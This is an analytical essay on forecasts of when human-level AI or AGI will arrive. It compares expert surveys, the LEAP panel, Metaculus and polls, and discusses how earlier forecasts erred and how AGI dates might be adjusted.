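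Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were given the probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and gave the years, while the other half were given the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve passed 50 per cent in 2047.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. If three researchers are certain of 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively, the average of their curves passes 50 per cent in 2040, but the average of their dates is 2057. The choice of curve matters most when the curve has to extend beyond the years the survey asked about. Suppose somebody gives HLMI a 30 per cent chance within 50 years. The total chance reaches 50 per cent after 97 years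 if the yearly chance stays the same, but after 74 years if the yearly chance doubles after year 50.

The format of the question made an even bigger difference. People asked for years put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Perhaps the second group took the years they were given as a hint about what was reasonable. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and weighted them equally, so 2047 combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057.

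### Tasks and occupations

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which they call full automation of labour. The forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the one for HLMI, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and one would expect the two dates to be close. Apparently separate groups answered the two questions (1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations), so individuals need not have contradicted themselves.

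Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or have estimated adoption despite the instructions.

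The list of jobs seems the most likely explanation, because "every task" brings no particular hard case to mind. The gap is also much smaller for the dates by which respondents saw a 10 per cent chance, which were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. The two groups therefore differed mainly over how long the hardest work would take to automate. When asked to name one of the last jobs to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, the fields where AI has since advanced fastest.

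The forecasts for specific tasks give another reason to doubt the HLMI dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. If respondents had changed their minds about HLMI because the steps towards it looked easier, the dates for those steps should have moved further. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the change may be due more to general excitement than to detailed reassessment.

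AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, still 56 years apart. Only 10 per cent of the people invited replied, compared with 15 per cent in 2023, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

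The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. These researchers would probably have given earlier dates. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect GPT-5 or anything later.

In these surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. That is a drop of 27 years in about eight years, which doesn't fit the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

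### A panel that votes on AGI

A survey like this records each person's views only once. The Forecasting Research Institute instead runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events. With a panel, researchers can see whether the same people change their minds, and can ask about events that are near enough for the forecasts to be scored.

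LEAP's definition of AGI requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Falling short in a single occupation could therefore delay AGI, as LEAP defines it, for years, and a system that a company kept for its own research would not count.

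The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

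People tend to leave out this condition when they quote the dates. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between 50 and 75 per cent, and the midpoint between the experts' dates for those two chances is about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that the experts as a group are less confident in 2050 than readers would think from the date alone.

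In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted on average that 23 per cent of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer. The summary appeared to present this figure as the chance they gave the scenario itself. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the summary after a reader pointed out the difference.

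Experts on the panel also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

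### Open platforms and quick polls

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores people when the outcome is known. This rewards accuracy on questions that close soon, but a question about AGI may stay open for many years, so forecasters get little feedback on it. They can also see the crowd's answer before giving their own, and those who choose to take part may be unusually interested in AI.

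Metaculus defines "general AI" by conditions that somebody can check. Among other things, the system must pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions, so a model that did every desk job perfectly would still fail without a robot. Benjamin Todd reports for 80,000 Hours that in December 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance of such a system by 2031, whereas in 2020 they had thought it about 50 years away. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave 2042, but for a harder milestone.

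Forecasters give much earlier dates when the definition of AGI is easier to meet. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra launched. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five.

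The sample is small, and the answers are hard to reconcile. About 66 per cent thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, but 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. So at least 18 per cent held both views. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

In an older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) found a median 50 per cent date of around 2040 to 2050, much like the recent AI Impacts dates. But their respondents were considering a less capable machine, one that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

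| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Milestone | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | Does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI: every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Portfolio, December 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | HLMI: every task | 2042 |
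| Portfolio, December 2024 | AI researchers, from the same sample | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Anyone who took part | General AI, with some physical skill | 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Most of the panel agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
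| Playtech, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Wide range of intellectual tasks | About 2029 (typical answer) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027 |

### What researchers expect to follow

The compressed century also depends on how much such machines would speed up progress. Grace and colleagues asked about 300 of their respondents to assume HLMI existed and estimate the chance of a dramatic rise in the rate of global technological progress. The median answers were 20 per cent within two years of HLMI and 80 per cent within 30 years.

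The typical respondent therefore thinks explosive progress is likely eventually but will probably not start immediately after HLMI. The chance of such progress would reach 50 per cent about 16 years after HLMI if it rose in a straight line between the two answers, or about eight years after if it rose faster at first. Counting from the latest HLMI date of 2042, that would be between 2050 and 2058.

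About the same number of people judged a more specific argument, that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. This is probably the closest that any large survey of researchers has come to asking about the compressed century. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even" chance of being broadly correct, which is more support than one might expect from a group that expects HLMI in the 2040s.

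All these medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Respondents may have settled views about what would follow HLMI, or they may choose round numbers when they know very little. HLMI also includes physical work, so machines could run the laboratories as well as plan the experiments. An AGI that could only do desk work would leave more of the bottlenecks in place, so the chance of a quick explosion should be lower.

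LEAP also asked its panelists to rate AI's impact on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity one of the century (level 8) and agriculture one of the millennium (level 9). Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would be at level 8 in 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. Although level 8 is called a technology of the century, it is far short of a century's worth of technological progress. If a compressed century well under way by 2040 would rank at level 9 or 10, the experts give it at most about a 35 per cent chance.

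The forecasters expect smaller health gains than Amodei does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that they expect life expectancy to rise by 10 years if AI progresses rapidly. By Amodei's figures, it rose by about 35 years in the twentieth century.

OpenAI's survey of 250 people found more enthusiasm, but it is less informative because any speedup would count, even one month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and that nearly all expected AI to bring it sooner.

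### The first forecasts were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century.

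Simon and Minsky were wrong. Good gave only a probability, so a single miss counts less against him. All three knew the field as well as anyone at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about experts who are confident of AGI today. But they were reasoning from a few programs that proved simple theorems or played draughts, and they had no long series of measurements to extrapolate from.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Many people had regarded chess as a summit of human thought, but a forecaster who used the date of that victory to predict when AGI would arrive would have been badly wrong.

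### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. The nearest substitute is a record of predicting smaller questions whose outcomes are already known. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what happened.

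| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
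| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Todd and most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the company leaders generally overestimated it, and he suggests allowing six to 18 months for anything they say will happen in six. The same correction would turn Hassabis's two to three years until AGI into two to nine. Todd derived this rule from forecasts of a few months, so it may not hold over years.

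AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Oddly, that is 12 years after the date they gave for machines that can do every task. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the prize problems, the one on the equations for fluid flow. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027. Formal validation could take several years.

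He says he underestimated the pace of progress because of two mistakes. One was misreading how models' test scores rise over time. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months. Its score rises from 2 per cent to about 14 per cent in nine months. A straight line through those scores predicts 30 per cent a year later, but the score would actually be about 72 per cent.

The other was to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's experts seem to have made the same mistake. In the spring of 2026, when METR's 80 per cent horizon stood at 1.5 hours, they expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every 216 days, close to the 207 days that METR had measured for the whole period up to early 2025. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude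 Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The experts' longer forecast was slower still, giving an even chance that the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even at the old doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would grow from the Mythos figure to eight hours in February 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was closer to the trend.

### Marking one's own work

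Todd has a stake in this result, because critics accused him of believing the companies' hype when he made his case for AGI by 2030 in March 2025. His finding that almost everyone else's forecasts were too slow helps defend that case. He chose which forecasts to include, and he graded the less precise predictions from his original article himself, judging about three on track and three or four too slow.

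Other people can check the more important part, his formal forecasts, because LEAP recorded them before the outcomes were known. He reports embarrassing misses as well as successes. Of the forecasts with an outcome so far, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too low. His forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion a year at the end of 2026, may turn out too high. A better test would use questions that somebody else picked in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such set, a survey by the website AI Digest, although the AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis and has its own forecasts to defend.

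The AI Futures Project also has a stake in how *AI 2027* is graded. It estimates, in a figure Todd cites, that the world has moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the 18 months from April 2025 to October 2026 would contain about 13 to 16 months of the scenario's progress, leaving the world two to five months behind. If the pace stayed the same, an event the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between March 2028 and January 2029.

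Some parts of the scenario were too slow. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion. The speed-up due to AI is also ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right. This is a very good record for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. But only its more ordinary predictions can be checked so far. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and a good forecast of revenue is little evidence about whether that will happen.

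The scenario also describes what its authors thought most likely to happen, which is different from the date by which they gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and no other year more than 10 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will still probably arrive in some other year. Treating the scenario as a promise of AGI in 2027 would therefore have been unfair even if progress had been slower.

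### Are the AGI dates too late?

How much to adjust experts' AGI dates for past errors depends on which earlier forecasts the correction is based on. On the FrontierMath test, progress that Todd expected to take more than five years took about one. Dividing the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI by five would move their date from 2050 to 2031. But forecasters were about right that the economy would carry on largely as before, and a correction based on that record would leave the date at 2050.

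The answer depends on whether AGI is more like a mathematics test or the economy. LEAP's definition resembles both, because it concerns the quality of a system's work but covers every non-physical occupation. Most of the misses in Todd's table involve mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers. These misses probably share a cause, the success of reasoning models since 2024, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones. Much of a lawyer's or manager's work can't be checked automatically, and the dates for AGI may be late because experts expect that work to take longest.

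The surveys give a better reason to suspect that the dates are too late. Forecasters who have taken everything into account should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected to give an earlier date next year, they should give it now. AI Impacts' respondents have moved the date for HLMI earlier in every survey since 2016, and Metaculus forecasters moved theirs earlier by decades between 2020 and 2024. This suggests that forecasters keep underreacting to news, although the HLMI date has been revised only three times, and the first revision was by a single year.

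People can also overreact. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that they belong to a small circle and that the most important evidence behind the report remains redacted. When a few people who know one another revise their views because of the same document, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the document itself. Even within that circle, most think the extreme dangers are more likely years away than months.

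The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some have gone too far. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He says he will be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows development and nothing close to SAR exists by the end of 2028.
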